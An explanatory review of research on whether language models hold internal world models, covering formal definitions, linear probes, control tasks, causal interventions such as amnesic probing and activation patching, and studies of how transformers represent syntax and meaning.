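# Evidence for semantic world models in language models

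## What a world model in a language model is, and how researchers look for one

A language model is a neural network trained on next-token prediction, which means guessing the next word or piece of a word (the *token*) from the text before it. Commercial models go through further training, and many also take images, but a language model in its basic form receives only text. The facts behind a text affect which words follow, so a network that kept track of those facts would predict the words better. Researchers call an internal representation that tracks such facts a *world model*. They look for one by reading, and then altering, the numbers that a network computes while it processes text.

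Researchers disagree about whether language models have world models. Melanie Mitchell (2025) describes the opposing views in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that a network trained to predict the next word learns "a compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the people and things the text is about. The computer scientists Subbarao Kambhampati and Yann LeCun are among those who attribute the success of these systems mostly to approximate retrieval from an enormous store of memorised text. In a 2022 survey, language-processing researchers split almost evenly on whether some network trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

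Good performance alone cannot show whether a language model has a world model. Mitchell recalls a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant and did well on photographs like those in its training set. Its developers then noticed that it tended to call a lesion malignant when the picture included a ruler, because malignant lesions in the training data were more often photographed with one. Researchers have to look inside a language model to find out whether it relies on such shortcuts or on some record of the situation.

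### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer splits the text into tokens and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand entries long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention mechanism moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. The layer adds its result to the vector that came in:

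h(next layer) = h(this layer) + what this layer computes

An *activation* is the vector for one token at one layer. The *residual stream* is the running sum that each layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

### What a sentence says about a situation

In the sentence "she poured the red beaker into the green one", the *syntax* is the arrangement of the words, with "she" as the subject of "poured" and "the red beaker" as its object. The *semantics* is what the sentence means, which it shares with differently arranged paraphrases such as "into the green beaker she emptied the red one". The *world state* is the situation that results, in which the red beaker is empty and the green one holds whatever the two held before. No word in the original sentence means "empty", and the amount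 in the green beaker depends on what both held earlier in the text. A network could fully represent the syntax, and even treat the paraphrases alike, without representing which beaker has anything in it.

Dynamic semantics is the study of meaning as change of state. Jacob Andreas's talk *Language Models as World Models* (2024) borrows its idea that a sentence updates a record of everything the text has established so far, and leaves open what the text has not settled. If she gives it to him, the record changes so that he has it and she doesn't, even if no sentence says that she no longer has it. Andreas also gives a reason to expect a similar record inside a language model. People who write instructions for mixing liquids do not ask anyone to empty an empty beaker or overfill a full one, so predicting the next instruction well requires some information about what the beakers contain. This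 argument suggests that the record would be useful, but it isn't evidence that the record exists. Andreas grants that a transformer has no place to store an explicit diagram of objects and relations, so any such record would be implicit in the activations.

### Weak and strong senses of "world model"

Gupta and Pruthi (2026) point out in *Beyond World Models* that "world model" has no generally accepted definition. The competing definitions differ mainly in how much they require. In the weak sense, a network has a world model if its activations encode the current state of what the text describes, for example that the red beaker is empty. The strong sense also requires the network to represent how actions change that state, so that it could compute what would happen if someone poured half of the green beaker back.

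Gupta and Pruthi use the strong sense, which requires a record of objects, their states, and the rules by which those states change. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting, formalizes the same idea as a model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Developers of video generators such as OpenAI's Sora also use the term, because the videos appear to obey physical laws. Gupta and Pruthi set that usage aside because plausible video doesn't show that a network's internal representations track states.

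Andreas treats being a model as a matter of degree and illustrates the degrees with models of the solar system. A printed map shows which planet is the largest but not where Mars will be in three weeks. An orrery, a clockwork solar system with a crank, can show where Mars will be if the user turns the crank far enough. It cannot show what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places, because the orbits are built into the gears. A gravitational simulator can show that too, but it needs far more computation and far more work to set up the starting conditions. Mitchell, summarising a blog post by Andreas on the same scale, puts a lookup table of memorised answers to a fixed set of questions below the map.

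In 2024 Andreas placed the language models of the time somewhere between maps and orreries, and perhaps higher when they can use tools or write out intermediate steps. Mitchell judged the models of 2025 similarly. She considered tracking who does what in a story to be orrery-like, but knew of little evidence that the models had anything like a detailed causal simulator.

Even a world model in the strong sense may fall short of understanding. Gupta and Pruthi use Douglas Hofstadter's thought experiment of a computer built from falling dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. From a perfect record of which dominoes stand and which have fallen, one could predict that a particular domino stays up when the input is 641, but the record would not contain the explanation, which is that 641 is prime. The experiments on language models test only what the activations encode and what the network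 does with it.

### A formal definition

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) give the most careful statement of the weak sense in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* They define a world model by a network's internals instead of its behaviour, noting that a program could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to call that a model of the game. They leave the effects of actions to later work.

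Their definition cuts the network in two at some layer and relates what lies at the cut to the world that produced the text:

```
        f1        f2
   X ------> Z ------> Y
   ^         |
 α |         | g
   |         v
   W ------> M
        φ1
```

A story about beakers fits the scheme like this:

| Symbol | Role | In the beaker story |
|---|---|---|
| W | the world that gave rise to the data | the laboratory and the person writing about it |
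| α | observation function, from world to input | writing the story down |
| X | input | the text so far |
| f1 | first part of the network | the layers up to the cut |
| Z | internal space | the activations at the cut |
| f2 | rest of the network | the layers after the cut |
| Y | output | probabilities for the next token |
| M | the world model | a list of which beakers are empty |
| φ1 | simple function from W to M | a person looking at the beakers |
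| g | simple function from Z to M | a reading taken from the activations |

The activations Z contain the world model M if φ1 = g ∘ f1 ∘ α, where ∘ means "applied after". In the laboratory example, this means that looking at the beakers (φ1) gives the same list of empty beakers as writing the story (α), running the network on it up to the cut (f1) and reading the list off the activations (g).

The word "simple" matters because, with no limit on g, any function of the activations would qualify: one could pick a function at random, call its result M, and define φ1 as whatever makes the two routes agree. A very complicated g would also work out the answer itself, so success would show only that the text contained enough information to do so. Li and colleagues therefore require g and φ1 to come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. g is usually linear. Choosing a class for φ1 is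 harder because nobody has a mathematical description of a laboratory, so Li and colleagues settle for functions that a person can describe and human labellers can compute.

That definition still lets in trivial cases, and the second half of their proposal is a set of conditions to keep them out.

The input may already contain the model. Li and colleagues therefore call M *learned* only if no simple function h from X to M gives the same result as reading the activations, that is, if no such h equals g ∘ f1. This condition is stricter than it looks. Counts of which words appear near which others already contain a rough linear map of some parts of the world, so they are a rival explanation for several well-known findings. Dynamical systems provide a second example. Suppose a system has n changing quantities and an observer records a single number at each moment. Floris Takens proved that, under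 mild conditions, windows of 2n + 1 successive readings are enough to reconstruct the shape of the whole system's motion. A network trained to predict the next reading might therefore seem to have discovered a hidden world, even though the same reconstruction can be made directly from a few successive readings.

Comparing X with Z is unfair if one space has many more dimensions than the other, because a linear function on the larger space has many more adjustable parameters. Li and colleagues suggest replacing f1 with a random function into Z. If a probe cannot recover M from the randomly scrambled input, the trained layers must be contributing something substantial.

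A network may also learn M because its task requires it. For example, it is unsurprising to find sentiment at a middle layer of a network trained to rate the sentiment of reviews. M is *emergent* if no simple function h recovers it from the output, that is, if no such h satisfies h ∘ f2 = g. Other researchers use "emergent" differently, for abilities that appear suddenly during training.

A world model can be both learned and emergent and still have no effect on what the network does next. Li and colleagues therefore define two degrees of *causal* world model. M is causally complete if it fully determines the output, meaning that some function φ2 from M to Y satisfies φ2 ∘ g = f2. They expect this only in small artificial settings, such as networks trained to add numbers modulo n. The weaker condition requires M to determine only one aspect A of the output. There must be a function h that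 extracts A from the output, and a function φ2 from M to A, such that h ∘ f2 = φ2 ∘ g. A must also vary, because the equation would hold trivially if A were constant.

Their illustration is the "sentiment neuron" of Alec Radford and colleagues, who in 2017 trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One neuron in it turned out to be an excellent detector of whether a review was favourable. When the researchers fixed the neuron at zero the network wrote negative continuations, and when they fixed it at one the continuations were positive. The neuron doesn't determine the next character, but it does govern one aspect of the text. (A later paper questioned the neuron's role in prediction; Li and colleagues find its results unclear.)

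They add that a world model may be *local*, holding in some situations but not others, and speculate that this is the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system. They expect the equations to hold only approximately. A rough fit is evidence that a world model explains part of the system's behaviour, and miscellaneous rules of thumb may account for the rest.

### Probes

In an experiment, the function g is a *probe*. To build one for the red beaker, researchers collect a few thousand texts for which they know the true state. They run the language model over each text with its weights frozen, and save the activation h at a chosen layer and token. Then they train a small classifier to predict the state from h, and test it on texts it has not seen. A linear probe computes

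probabilities of the labels = softmax(Ah + b)

where the matrix A has one row for each possible label, b is a list of offsets, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. With two labels this comes down to a single direction w and a threshold: the probe's answer is "empty" when w·h + b is greater than zero. Andreas gives the reason for keeping the probe this small. A deep network in its place could learn to parse the story on its own, and its success would then be no evidence about the language model.

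An even simpler method needs no training. Researchers take the average activation over texts in which the red beaker is empty and subtract the average over the other texts. The result is a *difference-of-means direction*. They can read the property from how far an activation lies along this direction, and edit it by adding the direction to the activation or subtracting it.

Yonatan Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces probing to work in 2015 that read grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write that the approach flourished between 2016 and 2019 and found many kinds of information in activations. They warn that researchers still have to be careful about what they conclude from finding information there. Belinkov's review is the standard list of reasons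 for this caution.

Whether a probe accuracy of 87.8% is high depends on the accuracy from always guessing the most common label, and on the accuracy the same probe gets on a network with random weights. Probes on random networks do surprisingly well, because the activations still preserve much of the input.

The probe may also score well because it has memorised the labels of individual words. For example, a part-of-speech probe can learn that the vector for "walk" goes with the label "verb", with no information about the word's role in its sentence (*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, 2025). To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned each distinct word a random part-of-speech label and used that label for every occurrence of the word. A probe can learn this *control task* only by memorising which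 label goes with each word. They trained the same type of probe on the real labels and on the random ones, and called the difference in accuracy the probe's *selectivity*.

They tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model that predates the widespread use of transformers. A linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units performed about equally well on the real labels, but their results differed on the control task.

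| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their ranking. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that each word is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

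Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that control tasks are too unlike language to be a fair comparison. In a control task, "love" must be always a noun or always a verb, so the best possible strategy is to memorise each word's label. They proposed scrambling the representation instead of the labels, though Belinkov cites later work showing that the two criteria are almost equivalent. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the length of the code needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure penalises memorising because it makes the code longer.

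*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raised a sharper problem. Its probing method scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on real parts of speech. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had pointed to the opposite. The paper attributed the contradiction to an assumption behind control tasks, that the representation cannot encode random labels and so any success must come from the probe.

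Control tasks are also harder to apply to world models. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. "The red beaker is empty" is a fact about a whole passage, so there is no single word to which an experimenter could attach a random label. Researchers now tend to design a control for the specific shortcut they suspect a probe could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a chain of written reasoning lead to success when the experimenters transplant them. Activations from earlier positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the true labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers still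 beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Belinkov also raises two problems that have no technical fix. A probe's result depends on the texts in the probing dataset, and few studies vary them. Researchers can also only probe for properties they have already thought of. Andreas raises this second worry about his own experiments. A model might represent the relation between a company and its chief executive one way for American companies and another way for the rest, and a probe built for a single relation would then do badly even though the information is there.

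### Changing the activations

Belinkov's most serious objection is that a probe and the language model are two separate systems. A probe's accuracy shows that information can be read from the activations, but not that later layers use it. Belinkov, Abhilasha Ravichander and Eduard Hovy trained networks on data in which some linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to read it. To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers can make a *causal intervention*, in which they change the activation and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts.

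One kind of intervention removes the property. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe to find a direction w for the property, then removed the component of every activation along w. If w has length one, this replaces an activation h with h − (w·h)w. They repeated the process with new probes until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they fed the altered activations to the rest of the network and measured how well it still predicted words. Any damage to the activations may hurt prediction, so they compared the result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. The procedure may also remove other information along with the target, so they supplied the true labels again and checked whether performance recovered.

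Elazar and colleagues studied BERT, a transformer that predicts missing words using the context on both sides. A probe on its final activations could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Removing that information left BERT's word-prediction accuracy at 94%. Removing coarse part-of-speech information cut accuracy to 62%, while removing information at random cut it only to 90%. Across the six properties they tested, how well a probe could read a property did not correlate significantly with how much removing it hurt word prediction. They suggest that BERT may have used the phrase boundaries at an earlier layer, and that the final layer still contains this information but no longer uses it.

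The method turned out to be less precise than these figures make it seem. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for 41 syntactic dependency labels. The original procedure needed 779 projections in a space of 768 dimensions. Word prediction accuracy fell from 94% to 9%, but 779 random projections lowered it to 5%, so the result was no evidence that BERT used the labels. Removing one difference-of-means direction per label, 41 in all, lowered accuracy to 79%, while removing 41 random directions barely changed it. LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property, lowered accuracy to 87%. BERT does seem to use dependency information, though much less than the original results suggested, and the estimate still varies with the removal method.

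Other interventions add to an activation or replace it. In *steering*, the experimenter adds a multiple c of a chosen direction d to the activation h, so that it becomes h + c·d. In *patching*, the experimenter runs the network on two texts and copies an activation from the first run into the second. If the red beaker is empty in the first text and full in the second, a network that uses this information should stop predicting instructions to pour from the red beaker in the second text after the copy. Some of the earliest experiments of this type gave encouraging results. Belinkov describes one from 2018 in which Mario Giulianelli and colleagues moved a language model's activations in the direction that a probe associated with the correct number of a verb, and the model made better predictions on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement.

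A failed intervention is weaker evidence against a world model than a successful one is for it. Li and colleagues compare the residual stream to scratch paper that many layers write on and read from. If an experimenter alters one layer at one token, later layers can still pick up the unaltered version from other tokens. In Othello-GPT, a network trained on Othello moves, editing several layers worked better than editing one.

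### A network that stores a property and does not use it

Li and colleagues point out that the internal space may split into two parts, with a world model in one part and the rest of the network reading only the other. An invented network with two-dimensional activations is enough to show this. Let the first number, h₁, be 1 if the red beaker is empty and −1 if it isn't. Let the second, h₂, be 1 if the last sentence contains the word "poured" and −1 otherwise. The network's probability for "refill" as the next word is 1/(1 + e^(−2h₂)). Eight texts give these values:

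| Number of texts | Red beaker | "poured" in last sentence | Activation (h₁, h₂) | Probability of "refill" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | empty | yes | (1, 1) | 0.88 |
| 1 | empty | no | (1, −1) | 0.12 |
| 1 | not empty | yes | (−1, 1) | 0.88 |
| 3 | not empty | no | (−1, −1) | 0.12 |

A linear probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 computes h₁ and is right on all eight texts. The network also behaves roughly as it might if it kept track of the beaker. On average, it gives "refill" a probability of 0.69 when the beaker is empty and 0.31 when it isn't.

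If we change the activation of a text in the first row from (1, 1) to (−1, 1), the probe's output switches from "empty" to "not empty", but the probability of "refill" stays at 0.88 because h₁ does not appear in the formula. If we change the activation to (1, −1) instead, the probe's output stays the same, but the probability drops to 0.12. The network's prediction therefore depends on the word "poured" and not on its record of the beaker, even though that record is perfect.

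In the same example, an intervention can wrongly suggest that the network uses the state of the beaker. The average activation is (1, 0.5) for the texts with an empty beaker and (−1, −0.5) for the others, so the difference-of-means direction is (2, 1). Subtracting it from the activation (1, 1) gives (−1, 0), and the probability of "refill" falls from 0.88 to 0.50. The whole drop comes from the change in h₂, which is in the direction only because "poured" was more common in the texts with an empty beaker. If the word were equally common in both groups, the direction would be (2, 0), and subtracting it would leave the probability unchanged.

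### Grades of evidence

Experiments on world models differ a great deal in what they establish, and it helps to sort them into four grades.

| Grade | What the experiment has to show | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | A simple probe recovers the property from activations, on texts it was not trained on | The probe may exploit a correlated property, or one that was in the input all along |
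| Not trivially readable from the input | The same type of probe does clearly worse on the input, or on a network with random weights | The later layers may make no use of the property |
| Causally used | Changing the representation changes the output as predicted, and a comparable random change does not | The edit may have moved something correlated, or the use may be confined to a narrow set of texts |
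| Used reliably in new conditions | The effect and the good performance both persist on inputs unlike the training data | Conditions that nobody has tested |

The grade "not trivially readable" corresponds to the "learned" condition of Li and colleagues, and "causally used" corresponds to their weaker causal condition. An experiment can meet "causally used" without meeting "not trivially readable", because a network may well use a property that the text states outright, such as a colour.

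Reliable use in new conditions is the hardest to show, and it matters most to anyone who wants to depend on these systems. In 2025, Quanta Magazine described a language model that researchers at Harvard and MIT had trained to give directions in Manhattan. Its routes were nearly perfect, but its performance collapsed when the researchers blocked a random 1% of the streets.

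## What has been found about syntax, for comparison

Researchers developed many of these methods on grammar and have run far more experiments on syntax than on world states. The syntax experiments show how one kind of structure appears inside a network and how well the early claims about it held up.

### The structural probe

A probe that labels one word at a time cannot show whether a network represents how a whole sentence fits together. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, designed a probe for complete *dependency trees*. In a dependency tree, every word except the topmost hangs from one other word. The tree for "the mouse by the cat moves" has the verb at the top and its subject directly below:

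```
moves
└── mouse
    ├── the
    └── cat
        ├── by
        └── the
```

The distance between two words is the number of links on the path joining them. "Mouse" is one link from "moves", while "cat" is two links away, even though it is next to "moves" in the sentence.

The probe is a matrix B. For two words with activations hᵢ and hⱼ, it computes

predicted distance = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. Training adjusts B to make the average difference between predicted and true distances as small as possible, over all pairs of words in thousands of sentences with known trees. Hewitt and Manning also fitted the squared length of a word's transformed vector to the word's depth in the tree.

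The square in the formula has a purpose, because ordinary distances cannot reproduce this tree. "Mouse" has three neighbours ("the", "cat" and "moves"), each one link from "mouse" and two links from the others. Two points that lie one unit from "mouse" and two units from each other must be on opposite sides of it, and three points cannot all be opposite one another. Squared distances can reproduce any tree exactly. One way is to give each link its own axis and let a word's coordinates record which links lie between it and the top:

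| Word | mouse–moves | the–mouse | cat–mouse | by–cat | the–cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| moves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| mouse | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the (first) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| by | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| the (second) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

"Moves" and "by" differ by 1 in three coordinates, so their squared distance is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which is the number of links between them. The squared distance also equals the number of links for every other pair. The squared length of each row is the word's depth, which is 1 for "mouse", 2 for "cat" and 3 for "by". A perfect probe would turn the activations into points arranged like these.

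Real probes predict these distances only approximately. To get a tree from the predicted distances, researchers join the closest pair of words, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any link that would close a loop. The *attachment score* is the share of true links that this procedure recovers. Suppose a probe predicts 1.2 for "mouse" and "cat", 1.3 for "cat" and "moves", and 1.6 for "mouse" and "moves", and gets the remaining links right. The procedure joins "mouse" to "cat" and "cat" to "moves". It then skips the correct link between "mouse" and "moves", because a path already connects them. The resulting tree has four of the five true links, a score of 80%.

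Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for ELMo and BERT but not for their baseline representations. They took this as evidence that the geometry of these networks' vectors implicitly contains entire syntax trees. On the scale above, the result reaches "not trivially readable" but not "causally used".

### Nearby words and nonsense words

Real probes make the mistake in the mouse example, linking the verb to the noun beside it. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes on BERT, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They also trained an extended version, the polar probe, which uses angles between vectors to tell which kind of link joins two words, such as subject or object. They tested the probes on 80,000 artificial sentences that varied one difficulty at a time.

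The distance between linked words in the sentence affected the probes' accuracy most. In sentences like "the mouse quickly and silently moves", the three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy on that link by 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy also fell for links deep in the tree. At a depth of ten, the probes were about as accurate as distances between the raw activations, which use no trained matrix. When a single phrase separated subject and verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are big", the probes tended to attach the verb to both nouns. They did worse when both nouns were singular or both were plural, so that either could have agreed with the verb.

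Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several causes. Most links in the training sentences join neighbouring words, which may bias the probe towards such links. The networks may also store syntax in a curved arrangement that no linear probe can capture, or represent some sentences wrongly. Overall, the probes still recovered far more links than the raw activations did, so the trees that Hewitt and Manning found are not merely a product of word order.

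The predictability of the words had little effect on the probes' accuracy. Diego-Simón and colleagues infer that probes should be more accurate on nonsensical sentences than on long or deeply nested ones. An earlier paper, *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021), gives reason for caution. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell suspected that probes for syntax exploit meaning. For example, a probe could link "cooked" to "dinner" because people cook dinners, without any information about the sentence's grammar. To remove such clues, they built a test set of "Jabberwocky" sentences, named after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, by taking ordinary sentences with annotated trees and replacing nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented English-sounding words that had the right endings. The trees stayed the same, so a probe that relied only on syntax should have scored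 as well as before.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tested two types of probe on BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT), and every probe did worse. The first type learns to recover the correct tree directly, and its attachment score fell by an average of 15.4 points. It still scored 20.4 points higher on BERT than on a baseline that combines fixed word vectors with word positions. They scored the second type, the structural probe, by the correlation between predicted and true distances. Here they used a baseline that ignores the words and always outputs the most common tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

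These figures are compatible with the later finding about predictability, because a probe can still use the meaning of an unexpected real word, while an invented word has no meaning to use. The figures also do not show that the networks lack syntax. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell point out that the probes may be at fault, since they had learned from ordinary sentences. They say a fair test would also train the probes on nonsense, but they did not have enough invented words to do this.

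They also warn that these probes recover a much simplified syntax. The links between words have no direction or labels, so a five-word sentence has only 5³ = 125 possible trees, some much more common than others. Adding directions and the 36 standard labels would raise the number to just over a billion.

### Probe accuracy and grammatical performance

If probes measured the syntactic knowledge that a model relies on, models with better probe scores should also make fewer grammatical mistakes. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, using the BLiMP benchmark to measure grammatical performance. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs. Each pair contains an acceptable sentence and a slightly altered, unacceptable one, and a model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

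They trained three kinds of syntax probe on each model, including the structural probe, and used the probes' scores to predict BLiMP accuracy. None of the three had a statistically significant relationship with overall accuracy. The structural probe's scores explained about 5% of the variation in accuracy between models, and the scores of a probe that predicts which word each word grammatically depends on explained none.

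Only one of the 13 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, the agreement of reflexives ("many girls insulted themselves", not "herself"), gave a significant correlation. Agarwal and colleagues doubt even this one because of a control probe they trained to recover how similar two words are in GloVe, an older set of word vectors in which each word has one fixed vector. That task is unrelated to syntax, yet the probe's scores correlated significantly with accuracy on irregular verb forms. With so many comparisons, an isolated correlation is weak evidence.

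Agarwal and colleagues found the same pattern in individual sentences. To choose "these casseroles disgust Kayla" over "these casseroles disgusts Kayla", a model would seem to need the link between the subject and its verb. They took four of the hardest sets of sentence pairs and checked whether the structural probe recovered the link that mattered in each sentence. In three of the four sets, for most models, the probe's success matched the model's in only about 40% to 60% of cases.

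A modest relationship would be hard to detect in this study, because there were only 32 data points and many of the models had similar BLiMP scores. Agarwal and colleagues also did not intervene on any activations, so a model might still use the trees that the probes recover. They did establish that a probe score cannot replace a direct test of grammar, which they call the gold standard.

### A mechanism for subject-verb agreement

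Interventions give stronger evidence, at least for narrow parts of grammar. After "the keys to the cabinet", a model has to predict "are" and not "is", although the nearest noun is singular. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, worked out how Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, does this in English and Spanish. The mechanism has two main steps:

1. One attention head, which is one of several attention units that work in parallel within a layer, writes the subject's number (singular or plural) into the residual stream at the last token. The signal takes the form of a single direction.
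2. A small set of neurons in the final feed-forward networks reads that signal and makes the matching verb form more probable.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà then used the direction they had found with English sentences to change the model's activations on Spanish ones, and the verb it predicted switched number. This result meets the "causally used" grade. The change of language makes it more convincing because a direction found with English sentences is unlikely to work in Spanish by carrying along a correlated English word, the way the direction in the beaker example carried along "poured".

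The finding covers one feature of the subject, not a whole syntax tree. Ferrando and Costa-jussà saw similar behaviour in other models of the Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 families. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extends the work on agreement to *circuits*, subsets of a network's connections that can do a task on their own. The study extracted 75 circuits for subject-verb agreement from five models. They kept an average of 89.5% to 93.8% of the full model's accuracy, depending on the model, and the worst circuit kept 80.9%. Circuits extracted from two random samples of similar sentences shared about as few connections as circuits extracted from sentences with common nouns shared with circuits extracted from sentences with rare nouns. The connections in a circuit therefore depend partly on which sentences the researchers happened to use.

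### A review of 337 articles

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) systematically reviews research on syntax in transformers through July 2025. It includes 337 of 636 candidate articles and records 3,074 individual results. Most of the studies reported that the models represent syntax. Of the 147 that used probes, 85% recovered syntactic information from the activations. Of the 140 that examined internal mechanisms, 79% reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge.

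These percentages are based on the researchers' own conclusions about their experiments. Graichen and colleagues warn that publication bias may have raised them, since researchers publish positive findings more often than negative ones. They still conclude that transformers encode a non-trivial amount of syntax, and the behavioural tests support this conclusion. On BLiMP, models averaged 72%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the best model matched or beat humans in 7 of 11 categories.

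Models did better where grammar depends on form alone than at the *syntax-semantics interface*, where it also depends on meaning:

| Phenomenon | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. | over 85% |
| Reflexive agreement | Many girls insulted themselves. | Many girls insulted herself. | over 85% |
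| Binding (who a pronoun refers to) | Carlos said that Lori helped him. | Carlos said that Lori helped himself. | below 75% |
| Words that need a negative context | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. | below 75% |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than six guys. | No boy knew at most six guys. | below 75% |

The pattern has exceptions. Several models matched or outperformed humans on ellipsis, which involves meaning, though BLiMP covers only a few cases of it and they may be easy. Outside BLiMP, in 1,557 results from 113 languages, the difference between form and meaning was less clear. Models scored above average on agreement and parts of speech, and below average on negation and on which arguments a verb takes. But they also scored below average on hierarchical structure, which is a matter of form.

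Probes succeeded about equally often on the phenomena that models handle well and on those they handle badly. Graichen and colleagues take this mismatch between probe results and model performance as further support for Agarwal and colleagues' doubts about probe scores.

Only 19% of the studies used interventions. Of the articles, 69% tested only English, and BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results. Larger models and those trained on more text generally scored higher, so the averages probably understate the grammatical ability of current systems.

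### Separating syntax from meaning

Jabberwocky sentences remove meaning from the input. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) instead tried to remove syntax and meaning separately from the activations. They mainly studied DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, and found broadly the same results in two much smaller models, Qwen2-7B and Gemma3-12B.

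They started with 2,098 short English sentences built on 96 templates. A template is a sequence of parts of speech. "We must carefully observe the rules" and "we can barely see the stars" share the template pronoun, modal verb, adverb, verb, determiner, plural noun. Acevedo and colleagues used chatbots to write three kinds of companion for each sentence:

- a "syntax twin" with the same template and an unrelated meaning
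- an English paraphrase with a different structure, such as "the rules must be followed with care"
- translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish

They ran the model on every sentence and made one vector per sentence at each layer by either averaging or concatenating the activations of the sentence's last few tokens.

Sentences with the same template but different meanings should share little except syntax, so the average of their vectors, the *syntax centroid* S, should keep the syntax and blur the rest. Likewise, the average over a sentence's six translations, the *semantic centroid* T, should keep its meaning. Neither centroid includes the original sentence.

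To remove syntax from a sentence vector X, Acevedo and colleagues subtract the part of X that points along S:

X without syntax = X − (X·S / |S|²) S

For example, if X = (3, 1) and S = (2, 0), then X·S is 6 and |S|² is 4, so the formula subtracts 1.5 × (2, 0) and leaves (0, 1). Elazar and colleagues applied the same operation to BERT, but with a probe's direction instead of a centroid. To remove meaning, the formula uses T instead of S. Subtracting the whole centroid would be a mistake because it would add the same vector, −T, to both a sentence and its paraphrase, making them more alike.

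To measure the effect, they compared neighbourhoods. Suppose the nearest neighbour of sentence 12 among the original sentences is sentence 40. If the model represents what sentences share with their twins, then twin 40 should also be close to twin 12. The measure averages over all N sentences and both directions:

similarity = 1 − (1/N²) (Σ rank among the twins + Σ rank among the originals)

The first sum uses the rank of the twin corresponding to each original sentence's nearest neighbour. The second does the reverse, starting from the twins. The result is close to 1 if the two sets have the same nearest neighbours, and about 0 if they are unrelated. For meaning, paraphrases replace the twins.

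Syntax and meaning showed different patterns across the layers. When the tokens were joined end to end, which preserves their order, similarity between syntax twins stayed above 0.7 in every layer. Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers, rose in the central ones, and did not clearly fall until the last. Shared words cannot easily explain this rise, since they are present from the first layer. The review by Graichen and colleagues found that probes most often read syntax best from the middle layers, but the studies behind that finding describe syntax as stronger there, not as limited to those layers.

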